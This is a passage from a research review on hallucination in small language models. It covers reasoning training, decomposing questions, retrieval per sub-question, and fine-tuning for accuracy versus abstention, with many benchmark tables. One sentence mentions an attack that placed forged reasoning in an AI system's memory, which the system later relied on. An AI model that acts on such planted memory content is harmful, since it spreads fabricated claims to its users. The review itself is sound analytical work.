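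gpt-oss-20b had lower fabrication rates at medium effort than at low effort, the opposite of what Zhao and colleagues found with real questions. But the rates count only finished replies, and at medium effort the model often ran out of tokens first. It finished 96% of the existence questions about invented names but only 48% to 60% of the others. On "where" questions about invented technical terms, it finished just 25%. If it was more likely to finish when it quickly declined to answer, the missing replies could account for the whole improvement. If every unfinished reply is counted as a fabrication, only the rate for questions about the meaning of invented terms still falls, from 54.8% to 52.5%.

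At low effort, gpt-oss-20b gave a location for 80.4% of the invented names, but when asked directly it accepted only 4.7% of them as real (existence column). A decomposition program could therefore ask "Does this exist?" as the first sub-question and stop if the model answers no. If the model's replies stayed the same, it would invent a location for at most about 5% of these names.

Jung and Gonen did not test such a program. It would reject some real but obscure things, and the models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on common real ones. Llama 3.1 8B would gain little, since it was more likely to accept an invented name as real than to give a date for it. The check would also miss errors like the Morpurgo answer, because Michael Morpurgo exists but didn't write the book.

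A reply that counts as an abstention can still contain a fabrication. Jung and Gonen read 64 such replies and found that 11 included a false claim about something related.

### The dispute over reasoning training

According to *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek reported that R1 improved on SimpleQA after its reasoning training, but OpenAI found that o3 hallucinated more than its predecessor, o1.

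Yao and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in the training recipe. They compared 12 reasoning models with versions that had no reasoning training or had reasoning switched off. Some developers fine-tune a model on worked reasoning and then apply reinforcement learning, while others use reinforcement learning alone. In the third recipe, distillation, developers only fine-tune the model on reasoning traces from a stronger one. The table shows the accuracy of both versions for six of the models.

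| Reasoning model | Recipe | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement | 23.8% to 28.5% | 76.8% to 79.0% |
| GLM-4-Z1-9B | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement | 3.5% to 4.5% | 48.2% to 50.6% |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | Reinforcement only | 4.9% to 1.8% | 45.4% to 15.5% |
| DeepMath-Zero (7B) | Reinforcement only | 5.3% to 5.9% | 54.5% to 34.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Distillation | 7.2% to 3.9% | 63.2% to 47.2% |
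| Qwen3-14B | Distillation | 7.8% to 5.2% | 60.6% to 62.3% |

All four models trained with the full recipe improved on both tests. The three trained by reinforcement learning alone lost accuracy on TriviaQA, and each of the five distilled models had a lower average across the two tests. The drop in distilled models matters to people who run small models, because many of those are distilled.

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared six pairs of models and found higher hallucination rates after reasoning training, regardless of the training recipe. One pair was DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, for which Yao and colleagues had found an improvement.

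Both findings could be correct, because the tests measure different things. Yao and colleagues counted right answers, and a model that declines to answer less often can give more right answers and more wrong ones. Li and Ng used TruthfulQA and a similar Chinese test, where a model must avoid repeating common falsehoods, and HaluEval, where it must judge which of two answers is correct. None of these tests directly measures how often a model makes up an answer when it doesn't know one.

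The recipes are also hard to compare. Yao and colleagues mostly compared the full-recipe models with instruction-following versions, but compared the others with raw pretrained models that were shown three examples. Some of the lost accuracy may not be due to fabrication. A judge model classified 14.7% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong outputs on TriviaQA as stuck repeating the same flawed thought, which can leave the model without a final answer. These outputs account for nearly 10% of all questions, so the repetition could explain up to half of the 20-point drop.

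Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, reviewed 58 sources on the dispute. They looked for a single change that, with everything else held constant, both improved reasoning and made a model less factually reliable, but no source established one. They point out that this leaves the question open and doesn't show that reasoning training is harmless.

The reward used in training probably affects hallucination more than whether a model reasons. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that reasoning models fabricate considerably more than non-reasoning models in long answers, but that training with a reward for factual precision, detail and relevance cut the fabrication rate by an average of 23.1 percentage points.

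### How a trace might lead to fabrication

One proposed mechanism is that the model invents support for its own guess. Zhao and colleagues asked gpt-oss-20b when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of AAAI, an association for AI research. At low reasoning effort, the model considered several years and declined to answer. At high effort, it claimed to recall his CV and the list of fellows on the AAAI website, neither of which it could consult, and answered 2005, whereas the reference answer is 1993.

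They found that gpt-oss-20b's wrong answers on SimpleQA first appeared 45.7% of the way through the trace at low effort and 17.2% of the way through at high effort. They describe this as appearing earlier, but the wrong answers probably appeared later when measured in tokens, because the high-effort traces were more than eight times as long. At high effort, the model also had many more tokens left in which to repeat and embellish those answers. This fits the idea that the model invents support for its wrong answers, but nobody tested whether it would decline to answer if the invented details were removed.

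A second explanation is that the model builds on an early mistake, as it can in a chain of sub-questions. Gekhman and colleagues found that traces containing an invented fact were more likely to end in a wrong answer, and that favouring traces without invented facts improved accuracy. But as Yu and colleagues note, the model produced the false facts on its own, so hard questions could have caused both the false facts and the wrong answers.

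Radhakrishnan and colleagues inserted mistakes into the reasoning of a closed model from 2023. The mistakes changed the final answer far less often in chains of thought than in decompositions. The only direct evidence Yu and colleagues list for reused errors comes from a deliberate attack that placed forged reasoning in a system's memory, where the system later relied on it.

The third explanation is that training discourages abstention. Reinforcement learning usually gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which creates the same incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues found in benchmarks. Li and Ng analyse what this reward does during training. If the model has probability p of answering correctly, only a share p of its attempts produce any update. The variance of the update, relative to its squared average, is

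$$\frac{p(1-p)}{p^2}=\frac{1-p}{p}$$

which is 99 when p is 1%. Learning is then slow and erratic. They argue that the model also has to keep its answers varied to find the rare right one, which increases the risk of fabrication. A model that always gives the same wrong answer gets no update at all and has no reason to change. This last result explains why a fabricated answer could survive training, but not why training would create new ones.

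Yu and colleagues' review gives the most support to the third of these explanations. Several studies have changed the reward and found that hallucination or confidence changed too, but nobody has yet trained copies of one model with randomly assigned rewards and everything else equal. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) states more firmly that reinforcement learning makes models abstain less. However, one of the two studies it cites for this, by Zhao and colleagues, varied how long already-trained models reasoned and did not train any.

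## Retrieving evidence for each sub-question

A search can supply facts the model never stored, which splitting a question can't do. Splitting helps the search, because a multi-hop question often lacks the words needed to find the right page. In tests with small models, however, combining the two has sometimes beaten a single search by a wide margin and sometimes lost to it.

### One search or several

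In ordinary retrieval, a small model called a retriever converts every passage in a collection into a list of numbers and does the same with the question. A program finds the passages, usually five or ten, whose numbers best match the question's and adds them to the prompt. The language model then answers from those passages.

*Resource-Friendly Dynamic Enhancement Chain for Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Ji, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where a single search could easily fail. The question is who narrated the 26-episode series that featured the British national museum with branches at five locations in England. The narrator's name is on a page about *The Great War*, a title that doesn't appear in the question. The paper's method, DEC, works towards the answer in stages.

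1. Split. The model writes three sub-questions, about the museum, the series and the narrator.
2. Search and answer. The program searches for the first sub-question, and the model reads the results and answers "Imperial War Museum".
3. Rewrite. The second sub-question mentions only "this museum", which is useless as a search query, so the model puts in the name. That search yields *The Great War*, and the third sub-question becomes "Who is the narrator of The Great War?"
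4. Stop. After the third answer, Michael Redgrave, the list is finished and the model combines the answers.

In other systems, such as self-ask, the model writes one sub-question at a time and must decide after each answer whether it needs another.

The museum and the series are bridge entities, which the question describes without naming and which the next search depends on. Some multi-hop questions have none, such as "Which planet has more moons, Mars or Venus?", an example from *Question Decomposition for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Ammann, Golde and Akbik, 2025). This question names both planets, so a program can run both searches at once without rewriting either query.

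### More evidence, slightly better answers

Searching with sub-questions can find more of the needed passages without producing many more right answers. *EfficientRAG* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared one search that returned 20 passages with sub-question searches that together returned about 20. Using sub-questions raised the share of needed passages found from 57% to 67% on MuSiQue and from 65% to 71% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but made no difference on HotpotQA.

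One experiment compared answers based on searches for each sub-question with answers based on a single search for ten passages. Llama 3 8B's exact match was one or two points lower with sub-questions on all three datasets. When a judge model graded the answers and accepted other wordings, accuracy with sub-questions was about two points higher on HotpotQA and MuSiQue and about the same on 2WikiMultiHopQA. With sub-questions, the model had twice as much text to read, much of it irrelevant. It had also written all the sub-questions before it knew any bridge entity.

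Ammann and colleagues tried to remove the irrelevant text with a reranker, a second model that reads each passage together with the original question and scores how well they match. The table shows their results in percent. A question counts as a hit if at least one of the passages it needs is among the top four or ten. Each question in the MultiHop-RAG benchmark draws on several documents.

| System | MultiHop-RAG: hit in top 4 | MultiHop-RAG: hit in top 10 | HotpotQA: exact match | HotpotQA: token F1 |
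|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 61.1 | 78.1 | 25.4 | 31.3 |
| With sub-questions | 65.5 | 81.0 | 26.1 | 32.3 |
| With reranker | 68.7 | 78.1 | 26.4 | 32.9 |
| With both | 76.3 | 87.2 | 28.1 | 35.0 |

The headline gain of 11.6% in F1 is relative. In absolute terms, F1 rose by 3.7 points with both additions and by one point with sub-questions alone. The retrieval and answer scores come from different benchmarks, so they don't show how much better retrieval improved the answers. A hit is also a lenient measure for multi-hop questions, because retrieving one of two necessary passages counts as a hit but leaves the model without a fact it needs.

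Part of the combined gain may come from a larger pool of passages. With five sub-questions plus the original question, the reranker could choose from up to 60 passages, compared with 20 without decomposition. The model wrote the maximum of five sub-questions for nearly every HotpotQA question, although two thirds of the HotpotQA questions need only two facts. Retrieval time on MultiHop-RAG rose from 0.03 to 18.9 seconds per question, mostly because the model had to write the sub-questions. Qwen2.5-32B generated the answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about small models.

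### The full loop on a small model

Ji and colleagues built DEC for small models and tested it with Llama 3.1 8B on 500 questions from each dataset. The table gives the percentage of replies that contained the reference answer.

| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, no search | 33.0 | 28.0 | 9.0 |
| One search | 37.2 | 22.6 | 6.8 |
| Self-ask with search | 35.2 | 44.6 | 13.2 |
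| DEC | 47.2 | 49.2 | 17.2 |
| DEC without rewriting | 36.5 | 27.8 | 8.7 |
| DEC without the initial list of sub-questions | 44.4 | 35.7 | 12.2 |

The DEC results are the best evidence that searching for each sub-question can help a small model. DEC beat a single search by about 10 points on two datasets and by 27 on the third. Token F1 rose by similar amounts, so longer replies don't explain the gain.

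Most of the gain depends on rewriting. Without it, DEC scored within about five points of a single search, since a query about "this museum" retrieves little. The same problem may explain why sub-questions written in advance improved answers so little in the experiments by Zhuang and colleagues and Ammann and colleagues.

DEC has one component that ordinary prompting lacks, a 3-billion-parameter Llama that Ji and colleagues fine-tuned to pick out distinctive keywords from each query. Removing it lowered the score by 6.6 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA but by only about one point or less on the other two datasets, so it doesn't explain the overall result.

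On 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, searching once gave worse results than chain of thought without search. Irrelevant passages can mislead a small model. For MuSiQue, the team also used a Wikipedia snapshot made for another dataset, and it may have lacked some of the necessary pages. Even with DEC, about 83% of the MuSiQue replies didn't contain the answer.

GPT-4o gained less from DEC than Llama did. DEC raised GPT-4o's score over a single search by 12 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA, 6 on MuSiQue and 1.5 on HotpotQA.

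### Sub-questions about passages already in the prompt

Another variant saves computation by searching only once and having the model question itself about the results. In *SQuARE*, Fleischer, Berchansky and colleagues (2025) gave two small Llama models five passages per question and told them to write and answer three questions of their own before answering the main one. These are the percentages of 200 HotpotQA questions for which the final answer contained the reference answer.

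| Model | Passages only | With chain of thought | With three self-written questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.0 | 26.5 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.5 | 31.0 | 33.5 |

The 8-billion-parameter model beat chain of thought by five questions, which could easily be chance, and the smaller model beat it by ten. Both models also beat chain of thought on TriviaQA and on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions, so the direction is consistent even where the gaps are small. Asking for five or ten sub-questions instead of three did not reliably improve results.

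The self-written questions often don't decompose the main question. In one example, the main question asks what nationality the anthropologists Alfred Gell and Edmund Leach were. The first self-written question asks about the areas of study of "Alfred Gell, a British social anthropologist", so it already contains half the answer. The model seems to be taking notes on the passages, which may help for reasons other than decomposition.

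The method also needs worked examples. Without them, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on TriviaQA dropped from 92.5% to 72.5%, below the 89.5% it reached with passages only. Part of the drop may be due to formatting, because the program more often failed to find the final answer in the reply.

*Evaluating Prompt Engineering Techniques for RAG in Small Language Models* (Mohammadi, Moeinian and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 prompts on 390 HotpotQA questions, again with the passages supplied. The table shows the most relevant prompts, with their average score from a judge model and the seconds taken per question.

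| Prompt | Qwen2.5 3B: mark | Qwen2.5 3B: seconds | Gemma 3 4B: mark | Gemma 3 4B: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.768 | 1.2 | 0.785 | 0.7 |
| Least-to-most | 0.758 | 3.6 | 0.818 | 3.9 |
| Chain of thought | 0.773 | 3.1 | 0.831 | 2.2 |
| Cite each document used | 0.788 | 1.6 | 0.843 | 1.2 |
| Split, answer with citations, combine | 0.806 | 10.0 | 0.832 | 8.0 |
| Best prompt for that model | 0.830 | 13.5 | 0.846 | 7.0 |

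Splitting the question with citations helped both models, while least-to-most prompting helped only Gemma. But Gemma did slightly better, in about a seventh of the time, when the prompt only asked it to cite its documents. The best prompts' advantage is probably overstated, because Mohammadi and colleagues chose them using the same questions they report results on.

The score gives 35% weight to agreement in meaning with the reference answer, 25% to factual accuracy, and 40% to coherence, completeness and usefulness together, so it is not the share of correct answers. One reply received 0.45 despite concluding that the answer was uncertain, although the reference answer was Bantu and the passages mentioned it. A long, well-organized but wrong reply could also earn a fair number of points.

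### When repeated searching lost to one search

The strongest contrary evidence comes from Sengupta and Wang, who tested several recent methods on Qwen2.5-7B with 500 questions per dataset. The figures are exact-match percentages.

| Method | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 25.4 | 14.2 | 2.6 | 14.1 |
| One search | 26.8 | 16.4 | 8.6 | 17.3 |
| PruneRAG | 19.7 | 15.1 | 2.6 | 12.5 |
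| Search-o1 | 19.4 | 12.8 | 4.8 | 12.3 |
| RT-RAG | 15.4 | 9.4 | 6.2 | 10.3 |
| PAGER | 11.8 | 8.8 | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| Answer first, then search | 29.6 | 20.8 | 10.2 | 20.2 |

The four methods between the "One search" row and the last row all search repeatedly. A fifth such method, GraphAnchor, averaged 17.9% but failed to finish about 43% of the questions.

The last row is Sengupta and Wang's own method. The model first guesses without reasoning, then writes out the facts that would make its guess true, and the program searches for each one. One question was which conference former football player Justin Bannan's college team now belongs to. The model guessed the Big Ten, on the grounds that Bannan played for Penn State and Penn State is in the Big Ten. The searches returned passages saying that Bannan played for Colorado and that Colorado had joined the Pac-12. The model then changed its answer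 to the Pac-12, which is the reference answer.

This method also decomposes the question, since its list of facts is a chain of hops with the answers already filled in, possibly wrongly. It avoids a long loop in which each search depends on the previous answer. The guess also serves as a fallback. When Sengupta and Wang hid the guess and its supporting facts from the model at the final step, the mean score fell to 14.4%. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, searching corrected 66 wrong guesses but changed 45 of the 127 right ones to wrong answers.

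It is unclear how far the low scores of the repeated-search methods can be trusted, because *PruneRAG* (Jiao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports very different scores for its own method. Each cell in the table below gives the exact-match score for one search, then for PruneRAG.

| Who ran it, and the model | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 49.0 / 52.8 | 23.2 / 33.0 | 7.2 / 15.4 |
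| Jiao and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 49.0 / 56.6 | 23.2 / 41.2 | 10.8 / 17.6 |
| Sengupta and Wang, Qwen2.5-7B | 16.4 / 15.1 | 26.8 / 19.7 | 8.6 / 2.6 |

PruneRAG beats a single search in every published comparison but loses to it in every comparison in the rerun. The models differ, but Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B are similar in size and age. Jiao and colleagues searched all of Wikipedia, whereas Sengupta and Wang searched only the passages that come with each dataset, which should have been easier.

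In the rerun, PruneRAG scored the same as Qwen with no search on MuSiQue and worse on 2WikiMultiHopQA. This suggests that the model struggled with the method's prompts or output format, though nobody has checked. If so, the scores reflect that pairing of model and method more than the effect of repeated searching. Both teams also found their own method to be the best, and teams that run their rivals' methods tend to find this.

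A single search is hard to beat on HotpotQA. In Jiao and colleagues' tests, all six rival methods that search repeatedly scored below it with both models, and self-ask scored below it in Ji and colleagues' test. On MuSiQue, which has more hops, all six methods in Jiao and colleagues' tests beat a single search with Llama 3.1 8B, and three did with Qwen3-8B. In Sengupta and Wang's results, however, a single search also won on MuSiQue.

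Zhuang and colleagues provide a partial test of answering first. They tested Iter-RetGen, which adds the model's previous answer to the question and searches again, without sub-questions. With Llama 3 8B, it was more accurate than self-ask on HotpotQA (58% vs. 42%) but less accurate on 2WikiMultiHopQA (47% vs. 55%).

A sensible system would therefore split only when it needs to. PruneRAG does this by having the model try each question first and calculating its confidence in the answer A from the probabilities of the answer's tokens:

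$$\mathrm{Confidence}(A)=\exp\left(\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i=1}^{|A|}\log P(a_i)\right)$$

Here |A| is the number of tokens, and P(aᵢ) is the probability the model gave to token i after reading the question, the passages and the earlier tokens. If the result is above 0.95, the program accepts the answer. Otherwise the model splits the question in two or, if it can't, names the key entities for another search. When Jiao and colleagues made Qwen3-8B split every question, exact match on HotpotQA fell from 56.6% to 42.0%, well below the score with a single search. Scores on 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue also fell, but stayed above those with a single search.

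### How the loop goes wrong

Small models often generate more sub-questions than they need. In Ji and colleagues' test of self-ask, Llama 3.1 8B used an average of 4.95 to 4.99 sub-questions per question, close to the limit of five that such methods commonly use, while GPT-4o used between 3.1 and 3.7. A search that returns nothing makes this worse, because the model responds with another query. When Sengupta and Wang asked Qwen2.5-7B which *Assassin's Creed* game is set in London, it planned to list every game and look up each setting, which by their count would take at least nine searches to reach the right one. Some developers use reinforcement learning to train models to search, partly to reduce unnecessary queries.

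More searches bring in more text, and the model may overlook what it has already found. Jiao and colleagues measured how often each method answered wrongly after retrieving every necessary document. With Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, the rate was 25% with one search, 23% with PruneRAG, and 46% to 57% with most of the other methods that search repeatedly. These rates are only roughly comparable because the methods found complete evidence for different sets of questions. Sengupta and Wang also blame overfull prompts, but the two repeated-search methods they could measure retrieved no more text on average than a single search.

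A wrong bridge entity is the most harmful mistake because retrieval makes it look well supported. In the Morpurgo example, the second search would find an accurate page confirming 1943.

The model may also answer when the evidence is missing. When Sengupta and Wang ran a single search for the Bannan question, the passages showed that he had played for Colorado but didn't give Colorado's conference. The model answered "Big 12" anyway. Colorado left the Big 12 in 2011 and rejoined it in 2024, so the answer is now true, although the dataset counts it as wrong. GraphAnchor retrieved the same passages, including one about a small college in Montana. The model labelled the evidence "sufficient" and answered with the Montana college's conference.

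### Declining when the evidence is missing

Most of these experiments can't show whether retrieval by sub-question reduces fabrication. Sengupta and Wang, Ammann and colleagues, Fleischer and colleagues, and Zhuang and colleagues measured only whether answers were right, so a wrong answer and an "I don't know" both counted as failures. Jiao and colleagues' measure of overlooked evidence doesn't distinguish between them either. Three of Mohammadi and colleagues' prompts told the model to say if the evidence was insufficient, and one of these scored lowest with Qwen and second lowest with Gemma. They didn't count how often the models declined to answer, so the low scores could reflect excessive caution or bad answers.

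Only Ji and colleagues tested abstention. They used about 200 questions from a version of MuSiQue in which roughly half the questions lack the evidence needed to answer them. Readers can reconstruct the counts from the published percentages. GenGround, a rival method, has the model guess the answer to each sub-question and then correct the guess from retrieved passages.

| Method | Answerable questions: right / wrong / declined | Unanswerable questions: declined / answered | Error rate, of all questions |
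|---|---|---|---|
| DEC | 27 / 19 / 58 | 79 / 15 | 17% |
| Self-ask | 6 / 22 / 77 | 78 / 17 | 20% |
| GenGround | 21 / 39 / 45 | 52 / 43 | 41% |

DEC declined 84% of the unanswerable questions, but also 56% of the answerable ones. Self-ask declined about as often and got far fewer right. GenGround made more than twice as many errors as either, perhaps because models tend not to withdraw a guess once they have made it. If so, answering before searching could increase both accuracy and fabrication, and Sengupta and Wang's scores would show only the increase in accuracy.

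Ji and colleagues compared DEC only with other methods that split the question. They didn't include a baseline that runs a single search on the unsplit question, so their test doesn't show whether splitting made the model more or less likely to fabricate. Adding components can increase hallucination. Barkley and van der Merwe found that a small model's hallucination rate rose when they gave it external tools.

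## Comparison with fine-tuned models

A decomposition prompt leaves the model's parameters unchanged, whereas fine-tuning updates them by continuing the model's training, in this case on questions with known answers. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce those answers, while reinforcement learning trains it with rewards for its own replies. Fine-tuning has often raised accuracy more than decomposition has, but models trained only for accuracy tend to stop saying "I don't know".

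### A few hundred examples

*When Do Decompositions Help for Machine Reading?* (Wei, Lawrie and colleagues, 2022) tested training with decomposition on BART, T5 and UnifiedQA (a T5 with extra training on question answering), which are now of historical interest. T5-base has only about 220 million parameters. The models read supplied passages and answered questions from HotpotQA and DROP, for which people had already written decompositions in BREAK.

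One HotpotQA question asks who co-founded View Askew Productions and produced numerous films starring Jason Lee. The models handled such questions in three ways.

- With no decomposition, the model reads the question and passages and gives the answer.
- With explicit decomposition, it answers in separate calls who co-founded the company, who produced the films, and who is on both lists.
- With implicit decomposition, labels for the plan's operations, here "select" and "intersection", stand before the question, and the model still answers in one step.

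When the models trained on all available data, no form of decomposition beat plain training on either dataset, and most variants tied with it. T5-base, for example, scored 33.7% exact match on DROP with the operation labels and 34.0% without them. The basic explicit chain did clearly worse, with or without labels.

The chain did worse because it blocks the learning signal. Training corrects a model by tracing the error in its final answer back through the calculation. In a chain, each sub-answer becomes ordinary text before it enters the next question, and the error can't be traced back through that text, so only the last step is trained. The earlier steps could not be trained separately because BREAK has no reference answers for them. Plain training doesn't interrupt the trace, and Wei, Lawrie and colleagues conclude that the models learned the steps implicitly. The models could also have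 learned shortcuts that skip a hop, which exact match doesn't distinguish from learning the steps.

Decomposition helped when training data was scarce. On HotpotQA, plain training overtook untrained decomposition between 100 and 250 examples for UnifiedQA and between 250 and 500 for T5. UnifiedQA had already learned from other question sets, and the T5 in this test had already learned from SQuAD, a set of ordinary reading comprehension questions.

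The researchers also sorted 50 wrong answers from the untrained chains by cause. In 40% of them, a wrong sub-answer caused errors in the later steps. In 18%, the last step failed. In the other 42%, the problem was in the dataset, typically because it didn't list a valid alternative answer. For example, one chain answered "Kevin Pollak" where the reference was "Kevin Elliot Pollak".

The share of spoiled chains may be higher than 40%. In the published example of a last-step failure, the question is whether Kwok Kin Pong or Edison Chen was born first. The sub-answers swap the two men's birth dates, and the last step correctly picks the earlier date. As printed, the error comes from the sub-answers, so the example is a spoiled chain.

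The missing aliases also affect the crossover. A few hundred examples can teach a model which form of a name the dataset prefers, so part of the benefit of training may come from learning that format. Every model had to answer from a text that contained the answer, so the experiment provides no evidence about fabrication from memory.

In *Learning to Decompose* (Zhou, Richardson and colleagues, 2022), neither fine-tuning nor good sub-questions made up for facts the model lacked. Without supporting text, a 3-billion-parameter T5 fine-tuned on 2,061 yes/no questions from StrategyQA scored 53.3%, barely better than chance. Adding human-written sub-questions raised the score to 59.7%, and adding the facts that answer them raised it to 84.5%.

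### A newer model with supplied text

Fine-tuning still improves a current small model's answers much more than prompting does when the facts are in the prompt. *Bactrainus* (Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B only the sentences needed to answer each HotpotQA question. Its exact-match score was 60.1% with a plain prompt, 63.2% with one worked example and 74.0% after fine-tuning on 90,564 questions. The 405-billion-parameter Llama scored 67.5% without fine-tuning. Some of the gain from fine-tuning again probably comes from learning the expected answer format, but token F1, which gives credit for partial matches, also rose by 12 points.

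Sub-questions barely improved the trained system that Barati and colleagues tested. They gave the sub-questions to a model that picks out the relevant sentences before another model answers, and the final score rose from 73.2% to 73.3%. This is a weaker test than a full chain, because no model answered the sub-questions. Dividing the work between models helped more, as separate models for selecting and answering scored 2 points higher than one model trained to do both.

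### Training a model to search

Fine-tuning is a poor way to add facts. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) reports that further training on plain text brought marginal gains on QASC, a set of eight-option science questions, while retrieval added about 30 points. Supervised fine-tuning on questions scored highest, but those models only had to pick an option.

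Another approach is to train the model to look facts up. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lets a Qwen2.5 model alternate between reasoning and searching Wikipedia. When the model writes a query, a program fetches three passages and adds them to the text, and the model continues until it gives an answer. The reward is 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise. Nobody shows the model how to split a question, but it learns to search more often during training. The training loss excludes the retrieved passages so that the model doesn't learn to imitate them. Including them lowered one version's average score from 43.1% to 34.3%.

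The table gives exact-match percentages for Qwen2.5-7B. All the trained versions used questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. IRCoT and Search-o1 are prompting methods that search repeatedly.

| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle | Mean of seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 13.4 | 40.8 | 18.3 | 25.0 | 3.1 | 12.0 | 18.1 |
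| Chain of thought | 4.8 | 18.5 | 9.2 | 11.1 | 2.2 | 23.2 | 10.6 |
| One search | 34.9 | 58.5 | 29.9 | 23.5 | 5.8 | 20.8 | 30.4 |
| IRCoT | 22.4 | 47.8 | 13.3 | 14.9 | 7.2 | 22.4 | 22.6 |
| Search-o1 | 15.1 | 44.3 | 18.7 | 17.6 | 5.8 | 29.6 | 20.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, no search | 31.8 | 35.4 | 21.7 | 25.9 | 6.6 | 11.2 | 20.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, no search | 27.0 | 53.7 | 23.7 | 29.2 | 7.2 | 29.3 | 27.1 |
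| Reinforcement learning with search | 39.3 | 61.0 | 37.0 | 41.4 | 14.6 | 36.8 | 38.5 |

(The published mean for IRCoT is 23.9, which doesn't match its seven scores.)

The trained searcher beat every prompting method on all seven datasets. Its lead over a single search was 7 to 18 points on the multi-hop datasets but less than 5 on the single-fact ones, so it seems to have learned the step-by-step searching that decomposition prompts are meant to produce. Three of the four multi-hop datasets were not in its training data. The 3-billion-parameter version gained less, scoring 32.5% compared with 27.0% for a single search.

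The prompting scores are probably too low. Chain of thought averaged 10.6% with the larger model and 1.5% with the smaller, well below direct prompting. This suggests that many replies contained the answer in a form that exact match rejects. Training on exact match removes that problem, so some of the 38.5% comes from learning to reply in a few words.

Other results point the same way. In *Hi-Q* (2026), self-ask and least-to-most prompting answered 15.6% and 13.4% of MuSiQue questions correctly, compared with 26.8% for a fine-tuned decomposition method, with GPT-3.5 reading the passages in each case. *ReSearch* (2025) also trains models to search, without using worked examples of reasoning. *SEARCH-R* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter decomposer wrote better sub-questions after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning alone. All of these figures measure correct answers,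 so they don't show how often the trained models fabricate.

### What accuracy training does to wrong answers

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also counted wrong answers and abstentions. It compared a prompt with several kinds of training on the same models, with and without retrieved documents. The table shows the percentages of questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined to answer.

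| Training | HotpotQA, from memory | MuSiQue, from memory | HotpotQA, with retrieval | MuSiQue, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 34.0 / 53.9 / 12.1 | 10.5 / 64.7 / 24.8 | 44.6 / 49.0 / 6.4 | 12.5 / 73.0 / 14.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 30.5 / 69.5 / 0 | 9.1 / 90.9 / 0 | 47.9 / 52.1 / 0 | 15.1 / 84.9 / 0 |
| R-Tuning | 23.2 / 26.7 / 50.1 | 4.5 / 25.2 / 70.3 | 47.9 / 46.2 / 5.9 | 14.4 / 68.3 / 17.3 |
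| Reward for right answers only | 40.2 / 59.8 / 0 | 16.4 / 83.6 / 0 | 62.9 / 37.0 / 0.1 | 26.1 / 73.7 / 0.2 |
| TruthRL | 33.2 / 18.9 / 47.9 | 8.2 / 16.0 / 75.8 | 52.3 / 14.9 / 32.8 | 15.0 / 15.9 / 69.1 |

Supervised fine-tuning made the model fabricate more in all four settings. The model never abstained after this training, and it was also less accurate when answering from memory. Rewarding only right answers raised accuracy, but it also raised the error rate when the model answered from memory. On MuSiQue, the model switched from declining to answering on about a quarter of the questions, and most of the new answers were wrong.

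With retrieval, the same reward cut errors on HotpotQA from 49% to 37%, because the model could find the correct answers to many questions it had previously got wrong. Accuracy training can therefore reduce fabrication when the model can retrieve the facts.

The effect also depends on how often the model declined to answer before training. In *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), training with a reward for right answers lowered Llama 3.1 8B's error rate on Natural Questions from 55.3% to 43.7%, but raised Qwen2.5 7B's from 44.5% to 63.0%. Before training, Llama had declined 6% of the questions and Qwen almost a third.

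Llama scored 16.4% on MuSiQue after training with a reward for right answers. In tests by Madhwal and colleagues, it happened to get the same score without this training when given gold sub-questions, though the question samples and prompts were different.

Training a model for accuracy can also weaken methods that rely on disagreement between its answers. Wei, Yang and colleagues sampled several replies from Llama and took the most common one. Before such training, this made Llama more accurate and more likely to decline to answer. After supervised fine-tuning or training with a reward for correct answers, Llama almost never declined, however many replies they sampled.

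### Training a model to decline

The oldest method in that table, *R-Tuning* (2023), finds the training questions a model gets wrong, replaces their answers with "I don't know", and fine-tunes the model on the result. In the original tests, on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, this improved accuracy on the questions that the models answered.

Fine-tuning models to say "I don't know" makes them decline questions they could answer. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) traces this partly to conflicting labels. The training data can label one question with an answer and another with "I don't know" even though the model represents the two almost identically, and the model then learns to decline both.

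TruthRL instead gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. This applies Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule, with a threshold of 0.5, during training. When Llama answered HotpotQA questions from memory, TruthRL removed about two thirds of its wrong answers and reduced its right answers by less than one per hundred questions.

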